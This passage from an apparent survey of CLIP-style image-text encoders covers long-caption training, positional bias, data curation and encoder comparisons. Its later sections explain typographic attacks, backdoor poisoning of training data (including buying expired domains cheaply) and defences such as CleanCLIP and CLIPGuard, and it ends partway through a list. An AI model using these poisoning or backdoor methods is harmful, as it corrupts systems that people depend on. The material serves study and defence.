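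The complete method also reduced the drop caused by swapping sentences on DOCCI from 9.7 points to 3.5. It worked less well on models that started from SigLIP's or SigLIP 2's weights, which still dropped by 6.1 and 6.5 points, respectively. Evidently a short round of fine-tuning can't fully undo a bias from pretraining.

The better text encoder helped image generation only slightly. The team put both encoders into a version of Stable Diffusion and generated pictures from 1,000 long captions. The pictures' average similarity to the original photographs was 0.528 with DeBias-CLIP and 0.515 with Long-CLIP. The generator could still attach details to the wrong object, and it drew a blue dinosaur when prompted for an orange dinosaur with a blue toothbrush.

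### Other ways to read further

TULIP, by Najdenkoska and colleagues, replaces the text encoder's fixed table of positions with rotary position encoding, which is common in language models. This encoding rotates the vectors that tokens use to attend to each other by an angle proportional to each token's position. The attention between two tokens then depends on the distance between them, not on where they are in the text, so the size of a table no longer limits the length of a caption.

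CLIP's weights were trained with the old position embeddings, so the new text encoder first has to learn to imitate the old one. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025), following TULIP, trains a copy of the text encoder with rotary positions to reproduce the outputs of the frozen original. This preserves what CLIP could already do with short texts. The copy is then fine-tuned on long captions.

*FineLIP* (Asokan, Wu and Albreiki, 2025) keeps Long-CLIP's stretched positions but changes how the model compares a picture with a text. It condenses the picture's patch vectors into a fifth as many, each a learned mixture of the originals, and does the same with the caption's tokens. The model then finds the most similar text vector for each condensed image vector, and the most similar image vector for each condensed text vector, and averages the similarities in each direction. This lets a detail late in the caption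 match one part of the picture directly. However, with a ViT-B/16, a search system has to store about 40 vectors for each picture, where CLIP stores one. Asokan and colleagues also acknowledge that FineLIP does less well on short captions and classification.

Their baseline used stretched positions, long captions and an ordinary contrastive loss, without FineLIP's matching or Long-CLIP's principal components. It scored 86.6% on Urban-1k after six passes through the data, compared with 79.5% for Long-CLIP after one. When they fine-tuned CLIP on the same captions without stretching the positions, it scored only 73.3%. A longer window and enough training are therefore the essential parts for handling long captions.

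*SmartCLIP* (2025) starts from the observation that a caption describes only part of its picture. As Lavoie and colleagues explain, it cuts each training caption after a random number of sentences. A small network, needed only in training, then uses the text to switch off the parts of the image embedding that the text doesn't cover. The shortened captions always include the summary. When Lavoie and colleagues removed the summary, SmartCLIP's text-to-image R@1 on Urban-1k rose from 87.4% to 90.1%, and it reached 92.5% when they also stopped shortening the captions. Removing the summary therefore helped a second model with a different training method, which makes their explanation more convincing.

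The next table compares these models using a ViT-L/14. The first three columns show text-to-image R@1, and the last two show how many points each model lost on DOCCI when Lavoie and colleagues changed the captions:

| Model | COCO | Urban-1k | DOCCI | First and fourth sentences swapped | First sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.4% | 56.1% | 63.0% | not reported | not reported |
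| Long-CLIP | 46.3% | 86.0% | 78.6% | −8.7 | −18.3 |
| TULIP | 46.1% | 91.1% | 79.1% | −7.3 | −16.1 |
| FineLIP | 46.2% | 93.9% | 84.4% | not reported | not reported |
| SmartCLIP | 48.5% | 90.1% | 82.5% | −6.9 | −15.9 |
| DeBias-CLIP | 48.1% | 95.2% | 85.6% | −2.0 | −12.1 |

The models trained for different lengths of time, so small differences between them mean little. A bigger problem is that Urban-1k and DOCCI captions also start with a summary, so a model can score well on them while making poor use of everything after the first sentence. Passages from reports or textbooks often have no such summary, and Lavoie and colleagues call for tests on such text.

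### Where the bias comes from

Relative positions don't remove the bias, since TULIP lost almost as much as Long-CLIP when the sentences changed places. Wu and Albreiki (2025) found an even larger effect in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*. They divided each Urban-1k caption into six segments, kept one, replaced the others with padding, and moved the remaining segment through the six positions. When they kept the first segment, moving it from the first position to the third lowered R@1 from 58.2% to 48.5% for Long-CLIP and from 66% to 6.5% for TULIP.

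The effect was in the same direction in both experiments but differed in size. TULIP lost 7.3 points when real sentences changed places and nearly 60 when padding came first. It may never have been trained on text that starts with a long run of padding, in which case the larger figure exaggerates the problem for ordinary text.

Wu and Albreiki also retrained Long-CLIP on captions with the sentences in random order. Moving the first segment to the end then lowered the score by 19.9 points instead of 30.3. The summary-first structure of the training captions therefore explains about a third of the bias in this test.

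CLIP's causal attention, which lets each token attend only to earlier ones, can't be the whole explanation either, because SigLIP's text encoder doesn't use it and is more sensitive to position than CLIP's. Lavoie and colleagues also tried averaging the final vectors of all the tokens instead of using only the end marker's, but Long-CLIP still lost 11.0 points when they swapped the sentences.

Image encoders have a similar bias. When Wu and Albreiki blanked out all but one segment of a picture and moved that segment around, CLIP usually did best when the segment was at the very beginning or end. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifier showed no clear bias, but CLIP's ResNet-50 did, so training on image-text pairs seems to create the bias or make it worse.

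### Larger text encoders

*LLM2CLIP* (2024) replaces CLIP's small text encoder with a language model, which can read long texts. Language models are trained to predict the next word, which doesn't teach them to give different captions clearly different embeddings. *LLM2CLIP* therefore first trains the model to tell captions apart by their embeddings, then connects it to CLIP with fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

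A larger text encoder isn't always better, at least when it starts from random weights. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, combined five image encoders with six text encoders of 3 to 145 million parameters. They trained all 30 combinations on two public datasets of about 3 and 12 million pairs, and averaged the results over 30 zero-shot tasks. These are the scores for the standard ViT-B/16 image encoder, which has 86 million parameters, after training on the larger dataset:

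| Text encoder parameters | Weight decay on the text encoder | Average zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 0.5 | 38.1% |
| 37 million | 0.5 | 38.2% |
| 63 million (the usual size) | 0.5 | 37.7% |
| 145 million | 0.5 | 37.0% |
| 145 million | 1.0 | 39.3% |

The cause was overfitting, meaning the model learned patterns in its training pairs that don't hold for other data. Larger text encoders lowered the loss on the training data but, past a certain size, raised it on COCO and Flickr30k. Weight decay counteracts overfitting by shrinking the weights slightly at every step. Doubling it for only the text encoder moved the largest of these four text encoders from worst to best, while doubling it for only the image encoder lowered the score by 0.7 points.

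The drop from 38.2% to 37.0% is small, but it appeared again when Char and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. The largest text encoder was still the best choice with their largest image encoder and the 12 million pairs. They suggest that the problem might shrink or disappear with more data, and CLIP was trained on over 30 times as much.

These results are evidence against enlarging an untrained text encoder when data is limited. They don't contradict *LLM2CLIP*, because a pretrained language model has already learned from far more text than 12 million captions contain. Char and colleagues used CLIP's usual limit of 77 tokens throughout. They suggest that longer, richer captions could be one way to make larger text encoders worthwhile.

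## Better data and added objectives, 2021 to 2026

The models for regions and long captions mostly started from pretrained CLIP or SigLIP weights. Other groups trained from scratch and changed the pretraining, first by choosing different image-text pairs and later by adding other objectives to the contrastive loss.

### More pairs and less cleaning

Google's ALIGN came out a month after CLIP. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) used 1.8 billion images with their alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to an image. They collected the images without a list of queries and did little cleaning. They dropped pornographic, small and very elongated images, along with any text that was shorter than 3 words, longer than 20, full of rare strings, or attached to more than 10 images. This removed labels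 such as "1920x1080" but left in text such as "file london barge race 2 jpg".

ALIGN scored 76.4% on ImageNet and CLIP 76.2%. On COCO, ALIGN was better at finding a picture from a text, with an R@1 of 45.6% against CLIP's 37.8%, and about equal at finding a text from a picture. Noisy data evidently works with 4.5 times as many pairs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's query list, because ALIGN also used different encoders, a different image size and half the batch size.

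Neither company released its pairs. The open LAION datasets became the public substitute, and *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) lists versions with 400 million, 2 billion and 5 billion pairs. LAION's creators imitated OpenAI's dataset, but *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that they used OpenAI's CLIP as the filter. They kept a pair if CLIP gave its text and picture a high enough similarity score. This filter probably removed correct captions that CLIP couldn't match to their pictures, so models trained on LAION can't learn from them.

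OpenCLIP's models, many of them trained on LAION, roughly matched the original CLIP models. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenCLIP scored 1.9 points higher than CLIP on ImageNet with a ViT-B/16 and 1.5 points lower with a ViT-L/14. On COCO text-to-image retrieval, OpenCLIP scored 9 to 10 points higher. Researchers still use OpenCLIP's models. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) tested two of them on driving scenes in 13 languages.

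### Changing only the data

DataComp, a 2023 benchmark by Gadre and colleagues, kept the training code and amount of computation fixed and varied only which pairs were selected from a shared pool of 12.8 billion web pairs. The best filter produced a ViT-L/14 that scored 79.2% on ImageNet, 3.7 points above OpenAI's. That filter favoured pictures resembling ImageNet's, so the score probably overstates the general improvement. Tschannen and colleagues raise a similar objection to DFN, a CLIP model whose training data was filtered by a network fine-tuned on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k, the benchmarks on which DFN did well.

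For MetaCLIP (2023), Xu and colleagues at Meta reconstructed OpenAI's method of selecting data instead of using a trained model as a filter. They matched scraped captions against a list of concepts like OpenAI's, discarded the captions that contained none of them, and capped the number of image-text pairs per concept, according to the web page of the follow-up project, *Meta CLIP 2* (Meta FAIR, 2025).

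The cap works by random sampling. If a concept appears in 2 million captions, a cap of 20,000 gives each caption a 1% chance of being selected for that concept. If it appears in only 5,000, all of them are selected. A caption stays in the dataset if it is selected for any of its concepts, so "A dog at the MIT Dome" would stay because of the dome, even though most captions about dogs are dropped. This sampling reduced about 1.6 billion pairs to 400 million.

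With 400 million pairs and CLIP's training settings, MetaCLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 70.8% on ImageNet, 2.5 points more than CLIP. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024) tested MetaCLIP's balancing on CC3M, a much smaller dataset. A model trained on half of CC3M scored 12.9% with balancing and 11.5% without it. Training on all of CC3M gave 17.4%, so keeping everything was better with this little data, though it took about twice the compute.

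### Captions in 329 languages

MetaCLIP used only English captions and so discarded about 60% of its data. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the concept lists to 329 languages and gave each language its own cap on matches per concept. A cap that suits English is too high to balance the data for a smaller language, because even the most common concepts stay under it. In the English data, concepts below the cap accounted for 6% of the matches, so the team set each language's cap to keep that share at 6%.

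In tests with a small ViT-B/32, English data gave 67.5% on ImageNet. Adding all languages with one merged concept list lowered this to 62.1%, and separate lists with the same cap gave 61.1%. Separate caps brought it back up to 64.7%, still 2.8 points below the English model. Multilingual models often do worse in English than English-only ones, and the team found that a larger image encoder and longer training solved the problem. XM3600 is a set of photographs with captions in 36 languages, and the last column gives R@1:

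| Image encoder | Captions | Pairs seen in training | ImageNet | XM3600, image to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 billion | 79.5% | not reported |
| ViT-L/14 | all languages | 29 billion | 78.8% | 58.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | English | 13 billion | 80.4% | not reported |
| ViT-H/14 | all languages | 13 billion | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | all languages | 29 billion | 81.3% | 64.3% |

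Meta FAIR concludes that training on English and other languages together improves results for both. The 0.9-point gain on ImageNet is weak evidence for this, because the best model was trained on the same number of English pairs as the English-only model, plus 16 billion pairs in other languages. No English-only model was trained on 29 billion pairs for comparison. Landmark recognition gives more convincing evidence, because accuracy rose from 52.8% with English captions to 65.8% with all languages when the total was 13 billion pairs in both cases. This is presumably because many landmarks rarely appear in English captions.

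The project's web page gives the size of the final dataset as 2.5 billion pairs, but Chuang and colleagues' conference slides give 5 billion, of which about 2 billion are English. The figure of 5 billion is more plausible because the larger English-only MetaCLIP dataset already had 2.5 billion pairs.

### SigLIP 2's additional tasks

SigLIP 2, which Google DeepMind released in February 2025, combines SigLIP's sigmoid loss with several tasks that other researchers had developed separately. Tschannen and colleagues trained it on 40 billion examples in batches of 32,000, which took about 1.2 million updates. The image-text pairs came from WebLI, 90% from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages.

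From the start, they attached a text decoder to the image encoder's patch vectors. For each picture, it learns to

- write the caption,
- give the coordinates of the box that a phrase describes,
- describe the contents of a given box.

Another model had generated the boxes by locating phrases from the alt-text in the image. For half of the captions, the decoder predicts all the words at once, so it can't use earlier words to predict later ones. The decoder's loss and the sigmoid loss have equal weight. The decoder is used only to improve the image encoder, and the released models don't include it.

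The last 20% of training adds two losses that use only images. Both train the image encoder to match a "teacher", a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's recent weights. In self-distillation, the encoder receives eight partial views of a picture and has to match the teacher's output for the whole picture. In masked prediction, it receives the picture with half of the patches hidden and has to match the teacher's vectors for those patches. Unlike the contrastive loss, masked prediction directly trains each patch vector to represent what is at that spot.

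These are the results for So400m, an image encoder with about 400 million parameters:

| Test | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| COCO, text to image (R@1) | 50.8% | 55.1% |
| XM3600, text to image (R@1) | 16.0% | 47.9% |
| RefCOCO, locating a described object | 64.7% | 86.4% |
| ADE20k, labelling every pixel (overlap) | 37.6% | 41.8% |
| NYUv2, depth error (lower is better) | 0.576 | 0.493 |
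| LVIS, object detection (average precision) | 39.5 | 40.5 |

The largest gain, on XM3600, comes from adding other languages and has little to do with the new tasks. An earlier multilingual SigLIP had already reached 50.0%. Tschannen and colleagues attribute the gain on RefCOCO to the decoder, but RefCOCO closely resembles the decoder's box task, and SigLIP 2 gained only about a point on ordinary object detection. Because the data and the tasks changed together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the other improvements.

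Filtering the data also reduced gender bias. The older ViT-L/16 model associated a random object with men rather than women more than 85% of the time, compared with about 57% for SigLIP 2.

SigLIP 2's smallest models had an extra round of training on 4 billion examples. At each step, a larger model helped choose the more useful half of 64,000 candidate pairs. This is probably why ViT-B/16 improved by 2.0 points on ImageNet but So400m improved by only 1.0.

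### Perception Encoder and the layers before the last

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue that a contrastive loss alone is enough if the rest of the training is good. They kept the dataset and the amount of computation fixed and changed a ViT-L/14's training one step at a time. Training on small images first and larger ones later halved the computation needed without lowering accuracy. The team used the saved computation to double both the batch size and the number of pairs seen in training, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. Because both changed together, the gain isn't evidence for larger batches alone. Most changes helped more on shifted test sets, such as sketches and odd camera angles, than on ImageNet.

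The final model has 1.9 billion parameters in its image encoder and processed 86 billion examples in training. Brief further training on 22 million videos with machine-written captions raised its text-to-image R@1 on COCO from 53.1% to 58.1%. It scored 85.4% on ImageNet, compared with 85.0% for the largest SigLIP 2 model, which has 1.1 billion parameters.

Bolya and colleagues then tested every layer of the encoder as input for other tasks. They connected a language model with 3 billion parameters to one of three layers and averaged the results over questions about images, documents and videos, and captioning:

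| Layer (of 50) | Average score | Questions about documents and charts |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 76.9 | 65.5 |
| 47 | 78.1 | 65.9 |
| 50 (the last) | 75.9 | 56.6 |

For object detection the difference was larger. The improved training raised the best layer of a ViT-L/14 by almost 10 points over ordinary CLIP, but the last layer hardly improved after the first change, so judging a contrastive encoder by its last layer underestimates it. The last layer probably improved so little because the final layers lose local detail as they condense the picture into the one vector that the contrastive loss compares.

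The team removed the last three layers and trained the rest with a language model on 70 million examples, to make the better features available at the output. The last layer of the resulting encoder, PE-lang, was its best. Another version, for tasks such as detection and depth estimation, learned from the original encoder's earlier layers and from Meta's segmentation model SAM 2.

The claim that contrastive training alone is enough therefore needs some qualification. Contrastive training produced the features, but PE-lang needed a round of next-word prediction to make them usable. Even the original recipe included a small extra loss that made the vectors of hidden patches match those of visible ones.

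### Captioning without a contrastive loss

OpenAI's reasons for choosing matching over captioning did not settle which of the two trains the better image encoder. CapPa, a 2023 Google model, learned only by writing captions, sometimes word by word and sometimes all at once. Its image features were competitive with those of contrastive models, and SigLIP 2 later adopted the same mix of captioning methods. OpenVision 2 (2025) dropped its predecessor's text encoder and contrastive loss and trained on machine-written captions. It did about as well as its predecessor when connected to a language model, and training a ViT-L/14 took 57 hours instead of 83.

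Captioning doesn't automatically teach a model where things are. Tschannen and colleagues compared large image encoders on RefCOCO, using a new decoder for each:

| Model | Training | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| CapPa | captions | 64.2% |
| CLIP | contrastive | 65.2% |
| SigLIP | contrastive | 67.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | contrastive, captions, boxes and image-only losses | 86.0% |
| LocCa | captions and boxes | 88.3% |

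The bounding-box tasks account for the difference, and LocCa, which uses no contrastive loss, did best. Tschannen and colleagues suspect that SigLIP 2 scored lower than LocCa because it was also trained on other languages.

The evidence on which image encoder works best for chatbots is mixed. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Apple's AIMv2 as an image encoder trained with a decoder that generates both image patches and text. Bolya and colleagues found that AIMv2's features were the best for answering questions about images, with the best layers of their own model, Perception Encoder, close behind. In Tschannen and colleagues' test, their own model, SigLIP 2, beat AIMv2 at the same size.

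Captioning has a clear disadvantage for search, because without a text encoder there is no shared embedding space.

### The strongest encoders in late 2026

Most image encoders now end up inside vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, published in October, connected 70 encoders to three small language models. They trained all 210 combinations in the same way and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks. These are some of the results for two of the language models:

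| Image encoder | Image width (pixels) | With Qwen2.5-1.5B | With Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 So400m/16 | 512 | 55.0 | 52.5 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-g/16 | 384 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m/14 | 224 | 53.0 | 49.1 |
| MetaCLIP 2 ViT-G/14 | 378 | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| Perception Encoder G/14 | 448 | 51.9 | 48.6 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 49.8 | 47.8 |

SigLIP 2 came first with both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. MetaCLIP 2 led by less than 0.1 points with the third language model, SmolLM2. Part of SigLIP 2's advantage comes from larger images, which help with reading documents, but it also beat OpenAI's CLIP at 224 pixels. It did so by 3.2 points with Qwen2.5 and 1.3 with Qwen3, which is a small gain for more than four years of work.

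The order isn't settled. The language models were all under 2 billion parameters, and the 70 encoders didn't include AIMv2, OpenVision 2 or the largest PE-lang. Bolya and colleagues had ranked that PE-lang model first in their own comparison, using the best layer of each encoder. The ranking also depends on the measure. Among the models here, Perception Encoder has the highest zero-shot score on ImageNet. MetaCLIP 2 is ahead of SigLIP 2 on XM3600 (64.3% to 59.7% for image-to-text retrieval) but behind it on ImageNet.

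Published VLMs often use older encoders than these. According to *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the LLaVA series and Molmo use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 2021, and Qwen2-VL uses DFN. *Firebolt-VL* (2026) uses the first SigLIP, and Meta's Perception Language Model uses Perception Encoder.

Replacing an old encoder doesn't always help. In the fine-grained study, switching from OpenAI's CLIP to the larger DFN model raised scores on recognising fine categories by 4.5 points and on general questions by 1.2 when a preliminary stage trained the connection between the encoder and the language model. Without that stage, the gain on fine categories shrank to 2.8 points and the general score fell by 2.5.

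## The first attacks: writing in pictures and poisoned captions, from 2021

Within months of CLIP's release, researchers found two ways to fool it without computing a perturbation for each picture. An attacker can write a word on a piece of paper and put the paper in the scene, or plant false image-text pairs on the web and wait for someone to train a model on them.

### Neurons that respond to both pictures and words

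In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons, the units that make up each layer, in CLIP's image encoder. They worked mostly on the last convolutional layer of the ResNet-50x4 model and looked at which pictures activated each neuron most strongly. They also fed the model pictures of written English words.

Many neurons responded to a subject in any form. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and a picture of the word "spider". By comparison, a neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, responded to photographs of faces but not to drawings of faces or to text. The team could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 CLIP neurons.

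If an object and its written name activate the same neuron, the rest of the network can't use that neuron to distinguish them. OpenAI's announcement, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Dollar signs on a photograph of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. When OpenAI's team put the word "iPod" on a picture of a meerkat eight times, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

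OpenAI called these "typographic attacks" and pointed out that they need only pen and paper. Better-worded class descriptions greatly reduced such errors, so the embedding probably still contains information about the apple.

### Why CLIP learned to read

Web captions often repeat text visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover or the name on a shop sign. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, recognising that a picture shows a book may leave dozens of possible captions, while reading the title usually leaves one. Reading therefore lowers the loss, and it rarely leads CLIP to the wrong caption during training, because few web pictures contain writing that contradicts what they show.

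Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, estimated that about half of the pictures in LAION-2B contain text and found that the captions often repeat it. They also trained CLIP models on selected parts of LAION, and the models relied more on visible text when the captions repeated it more.

The contrastive loss itself is probably not the cause, since Goh and colleagues found very similar neurons in an early version of CLIP that had learned by predicting captions word by word.

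### How well newer models resist

For several years, researchers tested typographic attacks mainly by adding digital text to existing pictures. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with a handwritten sticky note next to it. The notes carry 206 different words or phrases unrelated to the objects. The team also made two edited versions of every photograph, one with the writing painted over and one with the same text added in a digital font.

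Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note, so guessing would be right half the time. The encoders did this by zero-shot classification, and the VLMs answered a multiple-choice question:

| Model | No writing | Handwritten | Digital text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
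| MetaCLIP ViT-B/16, 400 million pairs | 98.6% | 58.7% | 35.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose the written word about two times out of three. Across all 99 encoders, handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 points on average and digital text by 36. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text is a fair substitute for handwriting, and it does predict which pictures will fool a model. Among encoders that scored above 90% without writing, digital text worked on 95% of the pictures where handwriting had worked. But it worked on 43% of all pictures, compared with 31% for handwriting, so tests with digital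 text overstate how often a handwritten note would fool an encoder.

The training data makes a large difference. ViT-B/16 models trained on about a billion samples from DataComp's web pool scored 88.7% on the handwritten notes when the pool was unfiltered, and 71.2% when OpenAI's CLIP had selected the pairs. A CLIP model that recognizes written words should give a high score to a picture with its own caption written on it, so the filter probably keeps many such pictures, and the next model probably learns from them to rely on written words too.

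Some of the most resistant encoders resist the attack only because they recognize written words poorly. The names of the released models show that the weaker ones trained for much less time. Several small ones lost no accuracy when writing was added, but they got only about 70 to 90% right without it. Such encoders lower the average loss, so the figure of 26 points understates the loss among better encoders. Smaller patches also seem to help encoders recognize writing, which makes them more vulnerable. Of the models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 scored 74.7% and ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, scored 69.2%. The number of parameters had no clear effect.

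LLaVA's results suggest that a large language model can make up for much of the weakness of its image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14. A warning in the prompt not to be fooled by typographic attacks didn't help. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's encoder also explains why the smaller Gemma 3 models did badly, but Gemma 3 uses a version of SigLIP. SigLIP encoders of that size scored 84 to 86% on their own, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 52.0%, so the weakness can also arise after the encoder. Consistent with this, a LLaVA that the team trained with a more resistant encoder was not clearly more robust.

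### Switching off the heads that read

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the part of the image encoder that recognizes written words. They trained linear classifiers on the class token after each layer of several OpenCLIP models, some to identify the object and others a word written over it. Object accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer, while word accuracy stayed low through the first half of the network, then climbed steeply and ended above 99%.

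Each attention layer has several heads, and each head adds its own weighted mixture of the patch vectors to the class token. To find the heads that read, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head the score

T = Σₓ [ Σ_{t in text} aₜ(x) / Σₜ aₜ(x) ],

where aₜ(x) is the weight that the class token gives to patch t of picture x in that head. The fraction is the share of the head's attention to the picture that falls on the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

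Dyslexify goes through the heads from the highest score to the lowest. It blocks a head from writing to the class token if this improves accuracy on pictures with misleading text, and it ends the search before accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by one point. It blocked 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L. The method needs no gradients because it doesn't change any weights.

The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without a wrong class name written on the picture. The blurring column is for a simpler defence, which uses a text detector to find the writing and blurs it before CLIP receives the picture. For the last column, the models had to choose from a short list the word shown in a picture.

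| Model | Ordinary pictures, before and after Dyslexify | Misleading text, before and after Dyslexify | Misleading text, blurred | Change in word reading with Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% | −30.5 points |
| ViT-L | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% | −30.3 points |
| ViT-H | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% | −12.2 points |
| ViT-G | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% | −13.7 points |
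| ViT-bigG | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% | −20.4 points |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures drops only slightly, though ViT-L also lost 1.7 points at naming aircraft models and 1.2 at naming dishes. The main loss is the model's ability to read, which is acceptable for some uses and not for others. Hufe and colleagues give the example of a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of melanoma pictures, misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4%.

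Blurring the text did better than Dyslexify with every model size and lost at most 0.3 points on ordinary pictures. It requires running a text detector on every picture, while Dyslexify adds no work after the initial setup. On this evidence, blurring looks like the better choice wherever running the detector is practical.

Dyslexify may also do little for VLMs, because it protects only the class token, and models such as LLaVA use the patch vectors, which still carry the text. Hufe and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who adapt to the defence. They argue that this isn't feasible because nobody can compute a gradient for the choice of a word. That rules out using a gradient to adapt, but an attacker can also work by trial and error.

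### False captions in the training data

Typographic attacks exploit what CLIP learned from genuine captions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds false image-caption pairs to the training data so that the model learns a mistake the attacker chose. A backdoor is a mistake that appears only when the picture contains a specific trigger, such as a small coloured patch.

CLIP's training data has no labels against which to check a caption. The loss pulls every picture towards its caption, and it pulls hardest on the pairs to which the model gives the lowest probability. If p is the probability that the model gives to a picture's own caption, the pull on their similarity is (1 − p)/τ. In the worked example with a logit scale (1/τ) of 100, the correct caption had a similarity of 0.30 and a probability of 0.993, so the pull is 0.7. If an attacker had paired the picture with the caption whose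 similarity was 0.20, that caption's probability would be 0.00005 and the pull would be almost 100, about 150 times as strong.

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) measured how few false image-caption pairs an attack needs. Making a model misclassify one particular picture as something they had chosen took 3 pairs in a dataset of 3 million, or 0.0001%. A backdoor, which makes the model misclassify pictures that contain a particular patch, took 300 pairs, or 0.01%. It needs more because the model has to learn to respond to the patch regardless of the rest of the picture, which takes many different pictures with the same patch.

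The same shares of CLIP's dataset would be 400 and 40,000 pairs. Carlini and Terzis worked with much smaller datasets, so the required number may not grow in proportion.

Getting false pairs into a dataset turned out to be cheap. LAION and similar datasets are lists of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains that have since expired, and whoever buys such a domain can serve later users different pictures that don't match the captions. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M in 2022, the share the backdoor had needed.

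A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint that changes if the file does, so publishing one for every picture would let users detect replacements. Checking the hashes would also reject pictures that a website had only resized or recompressed, so users would lose some good data.

A poisoned encoder can also pass its backdoor to systems that use it without further training. Even so, poisoning is only a small part of the research on attacks against VLMs and similar systems. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) compares 65 works, 11 of which concern attacks on training.

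### Removing backdoors and avoiding them

CleanCLIP, by Bansal and colleagues (2023), repairs a poisoned model by fine-tuning it on clean picture-caption pairs. It keeps the usual contrastive loss and adds two more, one matching each picture to an altered copy of itself and the other doing the same for each caption. The added losses never compare a picture with a caption, so they don't reinforce the link between the trigger and the attacker's text, and that link weakens.

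Other methods try to prevent the damage during training. RoCLIP matches a picture to the most similar caption in a random pool instead of its own, which breaks up planted pairs. SafeCLIP, also from 2023, starts by training each encoder separately on its own kind of data. It then sorts the pairs by how well picture and caption agree, and applies the contrastive loss only to those that seem safe. The safe set grows as training goes on. SafeCLIP's developers reported that it cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0%. (Safe-CLIP, with a hyphen, is an unrelated method for removing sexual and violent content.)

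Defenders can also search the dataset for suspicious pairs. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that poisoned examples have unusually few close neighbours in the shared embedding space, so standard outlier detection methods can find them. These methods could scan a dataset of 3 million pairs in 15 minutes on four GPUs. The researchers also found an apparently unintentional backdoor in the public CC3M dataset.

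Attackers had meanwhile made backdoors harder to remove. BadCLIP, by Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), optimises its trigger so that, even before poisoning, the model embeds pictures containing it close to the target caption. Training on the poisoned data then has to change the weights only slightly, which leaves less for a defender to notice or undo.

The most recent defence works on the picture and leaves the model alone. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, start from the idea that a trigger affects the embedding far more than its size would suggest. Their method, CLIPGuard, needs only the encoder's outputs:

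1. It covers one cell of a grid at a time and measures how far the picture's embedding moves.
2. In the most sensitive cells, the segmentation model SAM outlines candidate regions.
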